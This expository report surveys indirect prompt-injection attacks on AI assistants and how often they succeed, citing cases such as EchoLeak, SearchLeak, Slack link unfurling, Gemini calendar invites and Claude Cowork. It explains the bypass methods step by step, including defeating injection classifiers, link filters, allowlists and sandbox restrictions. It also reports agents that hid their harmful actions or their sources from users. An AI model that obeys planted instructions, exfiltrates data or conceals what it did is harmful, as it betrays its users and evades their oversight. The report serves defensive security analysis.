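PromptArmor reported the vulnerability to Slack on 14 August. Slack replied on 19 August that the evidence was insufficient because letting all members search public channels was "intended behavior". The reply addressed who can read public channels, but PromptArmor had shown that anyone who can post in one could affect answers containing other people's private data. In *Data Exfiltration from Slack AI via indirect prompt injection*, Willison (2024) took the reply as a sign that Slack did not yet understand the problem.

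PromptArmor published its findings on 20 August, and Slack deployed a patch the same day. Slack (2024) said that a malicious account holder could phish colleagues for certain data "under very limited and specific circumstances", and that it had no evidence of unauthorized access. SC Media noted that Slack did not name PromptArmor or confirm that the patch addressed its report, though Slack's statement mentioned a researcher's post from that day.

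The attacker needed an account in the workspace, so only insiders and anyone who had taken over an employee's login could carry out the attack. But on 14 August Slack AI had also begun to include uploaded files in its answers. PromptArmor had done its testing before that change and did not try an attack through files, though it expected that a stranger could hide the instruction in a PDF and wait for an employee to upload it.

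### Link previews that need no click

The Slack AI attack worked only if the victim clicked the link. But when an assistant posts a link in a chat channel, the chat program may open it automatically. Slack fetches any page that a user or app links to and shows a short preview, which it calls *unfurling*. Embrace The Red's *The dangers of AI agents unfurling hyperlinks* warned that an injected instruction could make a bot put private data in a link's address. Slack's servers would then send the data to the linked site's owner when they fetched the preview.

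Johann Rehberger, who writes the blog Embrace The Red, demonstrated the problem in 2025 with Anthropic's MCP server for Slack, which lets assistants read and post messages. In one test described in his *Security Advisory*, a user asked Claude Desktop to analyse a document and post a summary for the team. The document contained an instruction to read the latest message in another channel and include it in a link. Claude posted the link to a private channel, and Rehberger's web server received the message as soon as Slack requested a preview of the link. In another test, a source code file contained the instruction in invisible characters, and Claude Code leaked an API key from the developer's settings file in the same way.

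An administrator could have limited the server to posting in a single private channel and reasonably assumed that only the channel's members would see the messages. But with previews switched on, the owner of any linked website also receives any data in the link's URL. Restrictions on the employee's browser would not help, because Slack's servers make the request that carries the data out, whereas in ForcedLeak the browser made it.

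Rehberger reported the flaw on 27 May 2025. Anthropic archived the server two days later, though he could not tell whether his report was the reason. Anthropic had no plans to patch the server, which was still getting more than 14,000 downloads a week when he published his advisory. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-34072* (2025), an entry in a public register of software flaws, gives the flaw a severity of 9.3 out of 10, while Rehberger's estimate was 7.5. According to VulnCheck's *Anthropic Slack MCP Server Data Exfiltration via Link Unfurling*, the flaw affects every installation with default settings.

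The remedy is two lines of code that tell Slack not to preview links or media in the assistant's messages. People can still click on the links, so the risk from the Slack AI case remains. Removing all links would be stricter, but it is often useful for a summary to link to a document that people discussed.

Other chat programs have similar previews. PromptArmor's *Data Exfil from Agents in Messaging Apps*, which the press covered in February 2026, found that the open-source agent OpenClaw was exposed by default when people used it through Telegram. With previews on, even a private reply to one user can leak data, because the message only has to arrive. A setting in OpenClaw switches the previews off.

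### Invitations that wait for a question

In the Slack cases, an attacker needed an account or a way to get a document in front of an employee. A calendar invitation is easier to deliver. *Invitation Is All You Need!* (Nassi, Cohen and Yair, 2025) demonstrates attacks on Gemini that begin with event titles, email subjects or the names of shared files. It argues that an attacker needs no special equipment, no expertise in machine learning and no access to the target system.

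In one demonstration, the attacker sent a calendar invitation with an instruction in its title. The instruction had no effect until the victim asked Gemini about upcoming events, which brought the title into the model's context. Gemini then opened a Zoom link that streamed video of the victim. Other versions of the attack located the victim or operated appliances in the victim's home.

Google already had a defence that stopped text read by one part of Gemini from immediately activating an unrelated part. Researchers got around it by planting an instruction to act only after the user typed an everyday word such as "thanks", so the action appeared to follow from something the user had said (SafeBreach, 2026).

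*The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026), a later analysis, notes that the planted text takes effect only if Gemini retrieves the event. But an attacker can send several invitations, and people who use an assistant for their calendar ask about it often. The researchers reported their findings to Google on 22 February 2025, and Google had introduced mitigations by June, according to the blog PhantomCorgi. The details became public in August.

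A later attack on Gemini came closer to what a meeting summarizer does. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that researchers at the security company Miggo put instructions in the description of a calendar invitation. When the user asked a routine question about the day's schedule, Gemini summarized the user's private meetings and saved the summary in a new calendar event. In some companies' configurations, the attacker could open that event. CX Today's *A Google Calendar Invite, a Hidden Prompt* adds that the instructions were in everyday language and that Gemini seemed to the user to behave normally. Google has since mitigated the flaw.

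The attacker received the stolen summary through the calendar, much as the help desk delivered the data in the Supabase demonstration, so a check for suspicious web addresses would have found none. The audience rule would have prevented this leak. The attacker could read the new event but was not entitled to see the private meetings, so software that compared the event's readers with the people allowed to see those meetings would have refused to save the summary there.

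### What testers have found in notetakers

No published demonstration shows an outside guest using what they say in a meeting to make a commercial notetaker leak data in team chat. Researchers have shown parts of this attack separately: planted text in transcripts and invitations, answers that combine public and private channels, and chat messages that carry data out. The full attack is an inference from these parts. Tests of actual notetakers give some idea of how well the parts would work together.

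PromptArmor's *Granola AI Security Risks and Remediations* (2026) identifies meeting content and files from outside guests as the main sources of injection in Granola, a notetaker with desktop and mobile apps. PromptArmor found that the desktop app replaced images in the model's output with links, showed a warning with the full address before opening an external site, and did not run web code. The mobile app still displayed images, which an attacker could use to send data out. PromptArmor considered this hard to exploit because the mobile app worked mainly with trusted data. Granola promised to fix it in the week of 23 March, before adding features such as file attachments.

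Granola can send notes to Slack and other programs, but its model cannot operate these connections, and they bring no outside text into its context. A meeting guest therefore cannot make it search a Slack channel, as happened with the summarizer at Hanne's company. The guest's words can still reach Slack as part of the notes. PromptArmor recommends that programs receiving the notes label them as model output, not render images or web code in them, and not take irreversible actions based on them.

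Some products act on meeting notes automatically. Logbook, a small vendor's project-management software, lets clients join video calls through guest links and turns the action items into cards on a project board when the call ends. A client could add work to the board by saying something that the software records as an action item. *WhisperWar*, a scenario for testing AI systems, describes a more damaging hypothetical attack in which someone plays a sound clip during a call and the board deletes every project. It reports no result, and software that can only add cards could not delete projects.

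ZoomMate, Zoom's agent for searching and reporting on a user's meetings, can do much more than summarize meetings. PromptArmor's *Attacker Takes Over Zoom AI* describes an attack in which the victim uploaded a *skill* (a package of instructions and code) written by the attacker, then asked ZoomMate to use it for a weekly report. The skill's code contacted the attacker's server every few seconds for commands and sent back transcripts, messages and data from connected services. The report looked normal, and the code kept running on Zoom's servers after the victim clicked "stop".

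PromptArmor writes that a hidden instruction in an email would also work, but its detailed example uses the skill. Zoom warns users to install skills only from people they trust, and a guest on a call would have to get the agent to run code without the skill. PromptArmor regarded the agent's unrestricted internet access as intended, so it saw no specific flaw to report to Zoom, and it mentions no fix.

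A fault at tl;dv, another notetaker, did not involve prompt injection but gives an idea of what such services store. Paubox, citing a Dark Reading report of 4 August 2026, says a misconfigured database let any logged-in user look up other customers' meetings. A researcher found more than 180,000 records of completed meetings, belonging to more than 80,000 users, including government organizations in 23 countries.

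tl;dv replied that the database held only meeting identifiers, links to calls and email addresses. Transcripts and notes were accessible only for meetings that customers had chosen to make public. It fixed the fault within 24 hours of learning of this way in, and disputed the claim that it had left a single flaw open for six months, saying that it had closed an earlier, separate one. Even without transcripts, records of who meets whom can be sensitive, and they tell an attacker which calls are worth targeting.

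Some of the links also led into live calls. Paubox reports that the researcher got into about 80 percent of the meetings they tried, including one hosted by Malaysia's Ministry of Education. According to tl;dv, this happened in a few instances, when the organizer admitted someone with an unfamiliar name. Anyone admitted can speak, which adds their words to the transcript that the notetaker will summarize.

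## Office and personal assistants that search mail, files and the web

An office assistant may draw on anything its user can open, while a meeting summarizer starts from one call. Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant built into Microsoft's office programs, searches a worker's mailbox, stored files, internal websites and Teams chats when the worker asks a question. Other assistants also search the web or read a folder on the user's own computer. The user often doesn't choose which documents the assistant reads, so an attacker only needs the search to return a document he planted.

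### How a search mixes a stranger's email with company files

These assistants use *retrieval-augmented generation*, in which the software searches for passages related to the user's question and adds them to the prompt before the model answers. The search often compares meanings rather than exact words. The software divides each email and document into chunks, and a separate model called an *embedder* turns each chunk into a long list of numbers, which work like coordinates. Chunks on similar subjects get nearby coordinates. The software then computes coordinates for the user's question and fetches the nearest chunks.

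Suppose Hanne, the refrigeration saleswoman, asks her assistant what discount the supermarket chain expects. The closest-matching chunks might come from a draft contract, the private message that gives her company's lowest price, and an email from Felix, the chain's buyer. She is allowed to read all three, so a permission check removes none of them. The search ranks them by how closely they match the question, regardless of who wrote them, and all three go into the same prompt.

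Felix's email probably answers her question better than anything her colleagues wrote. If the company excluded outside mail from the search, it would remove the most common source of planted text, but the assistant could no longer help with much of her work.

### EchoLeak: one email and no click

In January 2025, researchers at the security company Aim Security found that they could extract data from Microsoft 365 Copilot by sending an employee a single email. The flaw is called EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711). Ravia (2025) gives the researchers' own account in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, analysed the attack from public material without reproducing it.

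Only an organization's own staff can use its Copilot, so the attacker had to get his email into an employee's search results. The researchers wrote a long email with many sections, each presented as a guide to a different staff matter, such as leave or onboarding, and each containing the same instructions. The software splits long texts into chunks, so the sections could match questions on many subjects.

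The team had also considered a subtler method, which was to scatter copies of one instruction widely across the search space by randomly changing the characters in each copy. In a test with one of OpenAI's embedders, such changes lowered a text's similarity to the original to 0.7, where identical texts score 1. A phrase about greeting cards and one about the philosophy of science scored higher than that when compared with each other. The researchers expected a model to still understand the altered text. However, they didn't know which embedder Copilot used, and the plain guide headings worked well enough.

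When the employee asked Copilot about one of these subjects, the search brought a section of the email into the context. The model then followed the email's instructions to find the most sensitive information in the context and put it into the web address of an image. The employee's browser requested the image as soon as the answer appeared, which sent the information to the attacker's server. The attack could take anything in the context, including the earlier conversation and any files Copilot had fetched.

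Ravia calls this a *zero-click* attack. The employee still has to ask Copilot a question, but it can be about ordinary work, and she doesn't have to click a link or mention the email.

### The protections that failed

One of Microsoft's several protections was a classifier that checked incoming text for injections before it reached the model. The researchers got past it by addressing the instructions to the human recipient and never mentioning an AI. A person reading the email might have taken it for an odd request from a colleague or supplier, and the classifier had little other information to judge it by.

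Copilot also removed outside links and images from its answers. Models write these in Markdown, a plain-text formatting notation that allows more than one way to write a link. The filter recognized the usual form but missed another valid one, which the page still displayed.

A content security policy then limited the sites from which the browser could load images. In ForcedLeak, the attack on Salesforce, researchers got around such a policy by buying an expired domain that was still on the allowed list. The EchoLeak team used a domain that Microsoft still controlled, which belonged to its chat program Teams. A Teams service would fetch a page from any web address it received, so the browser sent the data to Microsoft's server, which passed it on to the attacker's. The team had earlier found a similar relay in SharePoint, Microsoft's system for internal websites, but it required the victim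 to accept an invitation first.

Copilot normally cites its sources, which might have led the employee back to the email. But the email included instructions to its reader not to mention it, supposedly for compliance reasons, and Copilot followed them. Reddy and Gujral write that the victim would have seen nothing more suspicious than a broken image.

Ravia calls the underlying fault an *LLM scope violation*, meaning that text from outside the organization directs the model to the organization's internal data. This makes Copilot a confused deputy in Hardy's sense.

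### What Microsoft changed after EchoLeak

Aim reported the flaw privately, and Microsoft made some initial repairs in April 2025 before deploying a fix on its own servers in May. Both companies made the flaw public on 11 June. In its advisory, reproduced in exploitDog's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), Microsoft rates the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10 and says that it has fully mitigated the flaw and that nobody exploited it. Microsoft also told Fortune (2025) that its customers were unaffected. Customers had nothing to install because Copilot is an exclusively hosted service, according to the GCVE register. EchoLeak was a demonstration on a commercial product, and no real theft is known.

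The advisory doesn't explain the fix. Reddy and Gujral write that Copilot's filter now removes embedded images, and the kind of link it had overlooked, from outside content before the model reads it. They also mention reports that Microsoft introduced options to keep external messages out of Copilot's context in certain cases. These options would limit the search itself, and users would lose answers like the one Hanne wanted.

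Reddy and Gujral go further and propose sorting sources into levels of trust and answering each question from a single level. Copilot would use internal sources by default and consult outside mail only when the user asked for it. EchoLeak would then fail, because a question about staff leave would never retrieve the attacker's email. Hanne could ask for a summary of Felix's emails, or for her company's price limit, but she would have to compare the two herself.

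They also chart which defences should stop which steps of the attack. Their explanation of the chart refers to tests, but they state elsewhere that they ran no experiments, so the chart shows their reasoning rather than results. They expect a strict list of permitted image sites to block the leak. Microsoft already had a list, so a strict one would work only if none of the permitted sites relays requests.

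### SearchLeak: a second relay

A year later, researchers found another relay on a site that Microsoft permitted. *SearchLeak*, published by the data-security company Varonis on 15 June 2026, describes an attack on the search page of Microsoft 365 Copilot's enterprise version. The victim receives and clicks a link to this page, which is on Microsoft's own domain.

A search page's address can contain the search terms, so that people can share a search as a link. Copilot treated these terms as a prompt and followed any instructions in them. An attacker's instructions in a link therefore reached Copilot as the user's own request, as in the RoguePilot attack on Codespaces. Sorting emails and files by trust would not have helped, because Copilot took the instructions from the link.

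In the demonstration, Copilot looked up an email and put its subject line into an image address. Microsoft had a safeguard that turned image code like this into harmless text, but it ran only once the answer was complete. By then the browser had already requested the image, because the page displayed the answer as the model wrote it. The request went to Microsoft's search engine, Bing, whose image search fetches pictures from addresses that users supply. Bing's server then contacted the attacker's server.

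The list of permitted image sites that Ravia published in 2025 already included Bing and Teams. Checking every permitted site for services that fetch outside addresses might have found this relay too, and Varonis now recommends doing so. Varonis also advises developers to clean an answer as the page displays it, not afterwards.

Varonis warns that attackers could have stolen meeting notes, salary records and acquisition plans. Copilot could search such material, but the attack that Varonis describes in detail stole only an email's subject line. That can still be serious, because some services put one-time login codes in subject lines. In its advisory of 4 June, *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), Microsoft labels the flaw critical but scores it 6.5 out of 10, noting that the attack requires an action by the user. By then, Microsoft had fully mitigated the flaw and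 knew of no exploitation.

### Other ways out

Both attacks on Copilot sent data out through an image in the answer. Assistants that can write messages, run searches or execute code can send data out in other ways, some of which look harmless because the assistant doesn't appear to contact anyone new.

**A message to the assistant's own user.** Copilot Cowork is a Microsoft agent that carries out longer tasks across a worker's mail, chats and files. Microsoft says in its documentation that the agent will ask before it sends an email or posts in Teams. PromptArmor's *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files* (May 2026) demonstrates that the agent can message its own user without asking. The user can't change this. Only she receives the message, but it can include images from outside websites, which her mail or chat program requests when she opens it.

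In the demonstration, the victim uploaded a skill she had found online, then asked for a recap of her week. Five of the skill's 81 lines contained the injection. The agent collected download links for her recent documents and placed them in image addresses in a Teams message. A web address holds little text, but anyone with these links can use them without a login, so the attacker could obtain whole files. The attack succeeded in all five trials. It also worked when the researchers selected Claude Opus 4.7, which searched more thoroughly than the automatic setting and leaked more documents.

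PromptArmor presents this as a risk of the design rather than a bug, and reports no change to the exception. Administrators can block downloads from SharePoint, but staff then can't print those files or open them in Word or Excel. Microsoft did fix a separate flaw, described in PromptArmor's *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Controlled by Attacker, Bypassing Sandbox*. The agent ran code in a sandbox meant to have no access to outside servers, but a file service outside the sandbox would fetch any address the code gave it. A malicious skill could use this service to receive commands and send back the results, even after the user clicked "stop". PromptArmor reported the flaw on 24 June, and Microsoft confirmed on 19 August that it had mitigated the problem.

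Notion, a program for company notes and databases, added AI agents in version 3.0 in September 2025. In *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, Willison describes a demonstration by Abi Raghuram in which a user asked the agent to summarize a PDF. The PDF contained instructions in white text on a white background. They told the agent to put customers' names and revenue into a web address on the attacker's site and enter it in the search tool. The tool accepted web addresses as well as search terms, so this sent the data to the attacker.

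Users may not realize that a search sends information out as well as bringing it in. Willison suggested that Notion stop the tool from accepting addresses. He wrote this the day after the release and mentions no response from Notion.

**A permitted site where the attacker has an account.** Anthropic's Claude Cowork works on files in a folder the user selects. PromptArmor notes that Microsoft built Copilot Cowork on it. Claude Cowork runs code in a virtual machine that can contact only a short list of sites, including Anthropic's service for developers, where any customer can store files. In PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* (January 2026), nearly invisible text in a document gave the agent the attacker's key to this service. The agent used the key to upload the victim's loan estimate to the attacker's account without asking for approval.

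The main demonstration used Claude Haiku, a smaller model, but in another test PromptArmor got Claude Opus 4.5 to leak customer records the same way. Johann Rehberger had already found the weakness in Claude's chat product. Anthropic had acknowledged it but had not fixed it when PromptArmor published, two days after Cowork's release. Anthropic did warn users to watch for "suspicious actions that may indicate prompt injection", but Willison thought it unfair to ask that of people who don't program.

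Google's code editor Antigravity had a similar gap. Willison reports that its browser tool could, by default, open a site where anyone can create a page that logs incoming requests. PromptArmor used this to extract cloud credentials in November 2025. Google listed such leaks as known issues it was working to fix.

**A series of page visits.** Anthropic had designed web_fetch, the tool Claude uses to open web pages, to prevent such leaks. Claude could open only addresses that the user had typed or a search had returned, so an instruction to add private data to an address and visit it would fail.

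In July 2026, Ayush Paul found that the tool also accepted links on pages it had already opened. He built a site with a separate link for each letter and a pretext for spelling out the user's name. To give the name Mara, Claude would follow the link for M, then the one for A on the next page, and so on. The site's owner can read the name from the order of the visits, even though Claude never composes an address. Each choice among 26 links reveals up to about 4.7 bits (log₂ 26), so the method can extract short facts much faster than whole documents.

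Claude's chat product remembers details from past conversations, and Paul extracted the user's name, home city and employer. The site showed the trap only to visitors that identified themselves as Claude, which made it harder for people to notice. Anthropic stopped web_fetch from following links on fetched pages. It paid no bounty, saying it had already identified the problem itself. The change makes the tool less convenient when the page a user needs is one link further on.

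In each of these cases, the software checked something true about the request that didn't settle whether data was leaving:

| Channel | What the software relied on | What it missed |
|---|---|---|
| Image in an answer (EchoLeak, SearchLeak) | The image's site is on the permitted list | That site will contact other sites |
| Message to the user (Copilot Cowork) | The recipient is the user | Opening the message contacts other sites |
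| Web search (Notion 3.0) | The agent is using its search tool | The query can be an outside address |
| Permitted site (Claude Cowork) | The site belongs to Anthropic | The account belongs to the attacker |
| Page visits (web_fetch) | The link was already on a page | The choice of links depends on private data |

Most of these omissions can be fixed individually. For example, a mail program can refuse to load outside images in an agent's messages, and Claude Cowork's network filter could accept only the user's own key. But the developer has to think of each channel before an attacker does, and a new feature may open another. Willison still considers outbound channels the easiest of the three conditions to restrict without making an assistant much less useful, and OpenAI's Lockdown Mode for ChatGPT also restricts them.

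### Assistants that users assemble themselves

PromptArmor describes the agent's abilities in the Copilot Cowork demonstration as harmless in isolation and traces the risk to their combination. Microsoft makes the agent, the chat program and the file store, which form the whole path in that demonstration, so it could change any of them. No single company could change every part when a user combines tools from several makers.

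Suppose Mara, who manages rented flats, connects three MCP tools to an assistant on her laptop. The first opens her own spreadsheet of tenants' bank details, which is private data but includes nothing that a stranger wrote. The second fetches strangers' reviews of her flats from a booking site, but can't open her files or publish anything. The third edits the flats' public descriptions on that site, and publishes only what she or her assistant gives it.

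A guest then leaves a review with planted instructions. When Mara asks the assistant to improve the descriptions based on recent reviews, it may read the review, open the spreadsheet and publish the bank details on the booking site. Each tool has worked as designed, since the spreadsheet tool opened a file for its owner, and the booking site returned a review and accepted an edit from a logged-in customer. The makers of these tools could not have found this attack by testing their own products, because they don't know what else Mara has connected.

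The number of combinations also grows much faster than the number of tools. Ten tools form 120 groups of three. An eleventh adds 45 more, and checking that tool only by itself covers none of them.

The maker of the application that runs the assistant is better placed to prevent this attack than the tool makers, since every tool call passes through its software. It could stop the assistant from editing public pages after reading a review, much as Invariant's rule limits a coding agent to one repository. To do so reliably, it would have to know that reviews come from strangers, that anyone can read the descriptions and that this user's spreadsheet is private, though another user's might not be. The company that trained the model can make it less likely to obey the review, but is no better able to know these facts.

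Notion can connect through MCP to Gmail, GitHub and other services, any of which might add an outbound channel. Willison warned that the users who decide whether to enable these connections are unlikely to understand the threat.

OpenClaw, the agent that the intruder added to Cline's command-line program, takes this arrangement furthest. According to *ASTELD* (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026), it began as a weekend project that the Austrian developer Peter Steinberger released in November 2025. It runs on the user's own computer, takes requests through WhatsApp, Telegram and similar programs, and can run shell commands and open files. If the user also asks it to handle mail or web pages, it meets all three conditions of the lethal trifecta.

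After the project took the name OpenClaw in late January 2026, more than 60,000 people starred it on GitHub within four days, and the total passed 360,000 by late April. Stars measure interest rather than installations, and Li and colleagues caution against reading them as adoption by companies. They argue that the features that made OpenClaw accessible to people without technical skills also caused its most serious weaknesses: the chat interface, the broad access to the computer, and a marketplace where anyone could publish skills without a required review.

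Attackers distributed malicious skills through the marketplace in a campaign called ClawHavoc. The company Koi Security first found 341 malicious skills among 2,857, about 12 percent, and the total reached 1,184 as the investigation widened. These figures don't measure how many users were affected. A malicious skill can bring its own code, so it doesn't depend on prompt injection, but installing one still lets a stranger choose part of what the assistant does.

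Li and colleagues compared eight agent platforms and found none that both ran mainly on the user's own machine and had security fit for a large company. In February 2026 Steinberger joined OpenAI, and the project announced a foundation to look after OpenClaw. The foundation can change default settings and require reviews of skills, but it can't see which accounts and folders each user connects, and users can change the code on their own machines.

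## How often injections succeed against current models, filters and human approval

Published attacks such as EchoLeak prove that a stranger's text can reach private data through an assistant. They give little idea of how often this happens, because measuring a rate requires counting failures too, and a researcher can reword the text until it works and needs only one success to publish.

The newest models resist nearly all prewritten injections. Attackers who can retry and learn from each failure still succeed, so the success rate depends on the attacker as much as on the model.

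### A competition with 271,588 attempts

Gray Swan AI, a company that tests AI systems, ran a three-week public competition with several model makers and the UK's AI Security Institute. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people competed for $40,000 in prizes and made 271,588 attempts against 13 models. Of these attempts, 8,648 (3.2 percent) succeeded.

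The organizers wrote 41 scenarios. Eighteen involved agents that call tools such as mail or shopping functions, 15 involved coding agents, and eight involved agents that operate a screen with a mouse and keyboard. Each scenario gave the attacker one place to insert text into a half-finished task. In one, a user asks which emails are urgent, and an attacker who controls a marketing email has to make the agent mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary.

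In most scenarios, an attack counted as a success only if it passed two checks. A program checked whether the agent had taken the exact harmful action, and a language model judged whether the agent's final reply hid this from the user. The second check makes the published rates lower than the rates at which agents took the harmful action. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most vulnerable model, has a published rate of 8.5 percent, but it took the harmful action in about 16 percent of attempts and hid it in roughly half of those. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest published rate, 0.5 percent, but it also took the harmful action more often than that. A user who learns of the action may be able to undo it, but can't recall a file the agent has already sent.

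Injections had success rates of 1.0 percent against Claude Sonnet 4.5, 1.3 percent against Claude Haiku 4.5 and 4.8 percent against Kimi K2, an open model. Kimi K2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored similarly on a difficult science test, so general ability doesn't explain the difference in their injection rates. Dziemian and colleagues think a model's training matters more. Agents that call tools were the easiest to hijack, at 4.8 percent, compared with 3.1 percent for agents that operate a screen and 2.5 percent for coding agents.

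The success rate per attempt understates what a persistent attacker can achieve. Participants' injections succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the final results, and against Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. Successes kept accumulating roughly in proportion to attempts, so participants did not appear to be running out of ideas.

The most successful of 27 strategies was to write fake reasoning that imitated the model's own, which worked in 4.3 percent of attempts. Telling the model to suspend its safety checks worked in 4.1 percent, and promising rewards or threatening penalties worked in 4.0 percent. These rates are only slightly above the overall average, so no single strategy explains the results. The success of fake reasoning fits Ye and colleagues' finding that models identify who is speaking by how a text sounds. One template, which presented the task as a simulation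 with its own control panel, worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models with small changes.

The team also reran 2,679 successful attacks on every model. The 44 that had succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 worked on the other models 44 to 81 percent of the time, while attacks that had succeeded against the open model Qwen3 VL never worked on Opus. An attacker who finds wording that defeats the most resistant model can therefore often reuse it against others.

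Dziemian and colleagues regard their success rates as an upper bound for attacks that get only one attempt, because participants could see the whole conversation and knew which action to aim for. The researchers had also asked vendors to switch off their filters. But many participants were inexperienced, and a few skilled people produced a large share of the successes. A skilled attacker might therefore succeed more often than the average participant, even with less information.

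All 13 models now have successors. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the developer Reflection, lists further rounds of the competition up to August 2026 and describes a new bounty for attacks on agents as companies deploy them. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande et al., 2026) reports that attacks carried over from the competition now succeed less than 1 percent of the time against recent Gemini models and some Claude models.

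### When the attacker adapts

When old attacks rarely succeed against a model, that may only mean the model has learned to recognize them. *The Attacker Moves Second*, an October 2025 paper by Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, makes this argument about twelve published defences. They had been tested with attacks written in advance, but a real attacker can study a defence before choosing what to send. According to Kurakin and colleagues, the paper used a language model to keep rewriting the attacks, and success rates rose from nearly zero to over 90 percent.

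Kurakin's team, at Google DeepMind, tested current models in November 2026 with a more elaborate attacker. Sixteen agents work on the same scenario in eight teams. They share notes, see one another's best attempts and get partial credit for near misses. Together they can try up to 320 wordings. The table shows how many of 100 scenarios they broke, depending on which model ran the attacking agents:

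| Model under attack | Gemini 3.6 Flash attacking, 150 tries | Gemini 4 Argon attacking, 150 tries | Gemini 4 Argon attacking, 320 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 0 | 13 | 34 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 24 | 66 | 90 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 21 | 69 | 94 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 83 | 97 | 99 |
| Kimi K3 | 91 | 95 | 99 |
| GLM-5.3 | 92 | 99 | 99 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 94 | 99 | 99 |

The stronger attacker, which gets more tries, succeeds against Gemini 4 Argon in a third of the scenarios, though the model looks immune to the weaker one. If attackers can use each new model as soon as defenders do, a model may become less resistant after release even if it doesn't change.

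The planted instructions in this test asked for harmless actions unrelated to the user's task, such as recording blood pressure readings while the agent was booking a tutor. The researchers chose such goals because a model might refuse a harmful request for being harmful, yet still follow other planted instructions. The results may therefore overstate the danger from plainly harmful requests, and are more relevant to requests that look normal out of context, such as forwarding an email. A real attacker would also rarely get a score after each try, though they could practise on their own copy of a product.

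The team switched off Google's additional protections for these tests. In a smaller test with the protections on, a version of the attacker succeeded against Gemini 3.6 Flash in 6 of 80 scenarios within 25 tries. A publicly available attack program succeeded in 2.

Yin, Jin and colleagues (2026) show in *Climbing the Hill* that an injection test can report a 0 percent success rate because the attacker is weak. They trained a small open model to write injections by rewarding it for each success. This training fails against a strong target because no attempt succeeds, so the attacker has nothing to learn from. For this reason, two earlier training methods scored 0 percent against OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Luna and GPT-5.6-Terra.

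The team then trained the attacker on an easier target, GPT-5-nano, before moving it to Luna and finally to Terra. Within ten tries, it succeeded in 93.8 percent of test cases against Luna and 45.0 percent against Terra. It also succeeded in 47.3 percent against GPT-6-Luna, a newer model it had never trained against. *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that an attacker built by OpenAI substantially outperformed the human participants on scenarios from the Gray Swan competition, though people may still find kinds of attack it misses.

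Tests of finished coding agents are much smaller. In *IterInject* (2026), researchers tried to make Claude Code do nine things, such as read a sensitive file. They succeeded with one when they wrote the disguised instruction in a single attempt, and with five when they revised it using feedback. *AutoRedClaw* (2026) reports that standard injections hijacked OpenAI's Codex in 7 of 30 cases and Claude Code, running the older Claude Sonnet 4.5, in 5 of 30. With so few cases, the difference between the two could be due to chance.

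### What a filter can recognize

Many companies add a filter, usually a small model that scores incoming text for signs of injection. A filter can miss attacks or block harmless text. *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (2026) reports that a Protect AI filter flagged none of 19 sets of files containing attacks, though it caught all three blatant examples included as a check. The researchers gave the filter only the first 512 tokens of each set, which may have left out some of the planted text. A product that cuts its input the same way would also miss any attack that appears later in the text.

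Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tested filters on text with no suspicious vocabulary. They wrote 4,200 pairs of business emails that differ in one clause. In one email, the sender falsely claims that company policy already authorizes the assistant to send acknowledgments. In the other, he says only that an automatic reply would be fine. A filter that could tell the two kinds apart would consistently score the false claim higher. When emails of the two kinds were matched at random, two versions of Meta's Prompt Guard scored the false claim higher 43 and 59 percent of the time, where guessing would give 50 percent.

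This is a hard test, since nothing in an email can prove what the company's policy is. It doesn't measure how well these filters catch ordinary injections, but attackers can choose to write this kind of text. When the researchers used an automated process to revise false claims about who was asking and who had approved the request, they hijacked an email assistant in 96.7 percent of cases, compared with under 1 percent for fixed attacks.

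Training a model to resist injection didn't help with these emails either. A Llama model asked only to summarize emails replied to 54 percent of those containing the false claim, and a version with extra training against injection replied to 88 percent. The researchers suggest that this training may have taught the model to react to familiar attack patterns. The result comes from one fairly old open model.

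### Must an agent always fall for some injection?

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian make a broader, informal argument that an agent that can't check claims will either obey some attackers or refuse some honest people, whatever fixed rule it follows. Some actions are right only if a certain fact is true, for example that a department head approved a refund. An attacker can write that she did, and the agent receives the same words whether the claim is true or false, so it has to treat both cases alike.

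The argument depends on the agent having only the text to go on and no way to check it, and would apply equally to a clerk who had only a letter. The paper acknowledges this when it says the agent lacks "evidence it does not possess at decision time". If the refund software looks up the approval in a record that outsiders can't edit, it can tell a true claim of approval from a false one.

The argument also doesn't rule out defenses that refuse some honest requests. An assistant that never sends bank details to a new address will occasionally annoy a tenant with a good reason to ask, but many companies would accept that. The "always" in the paper's title is therefore too strong for agents that can verify claims or refuse whole classes of action. The argument can't be used to predict how often attacks will succeed, but it is a reason to doubt that better filters or training alone will bring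 the rate to zero.

### What people approve

Meta's Agents Rule of Two calls for supervision, such as human approval, when an agent needs all three risky properties. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 percent of the coding agent's permission requests. Most of those requests are probably harmless, so the high rate alone doesn't prove carelessness. But users reject 39 percent of the plans the agent submits for approval, which suggests that they read plans more closely than individual commands.

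Anthropic paid 1,053 testers to do coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more requests, a decline often called *approval fatigue*.

Anthropic compared the testers with *auto mode*, in which a classifier reviews each tool call instead of the user. The classifier is meant to block actions that are destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment. After repeated blocks, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89 percent. The testers caught only six that it missed, so using both would have stopped 943, or 89.6 percent.

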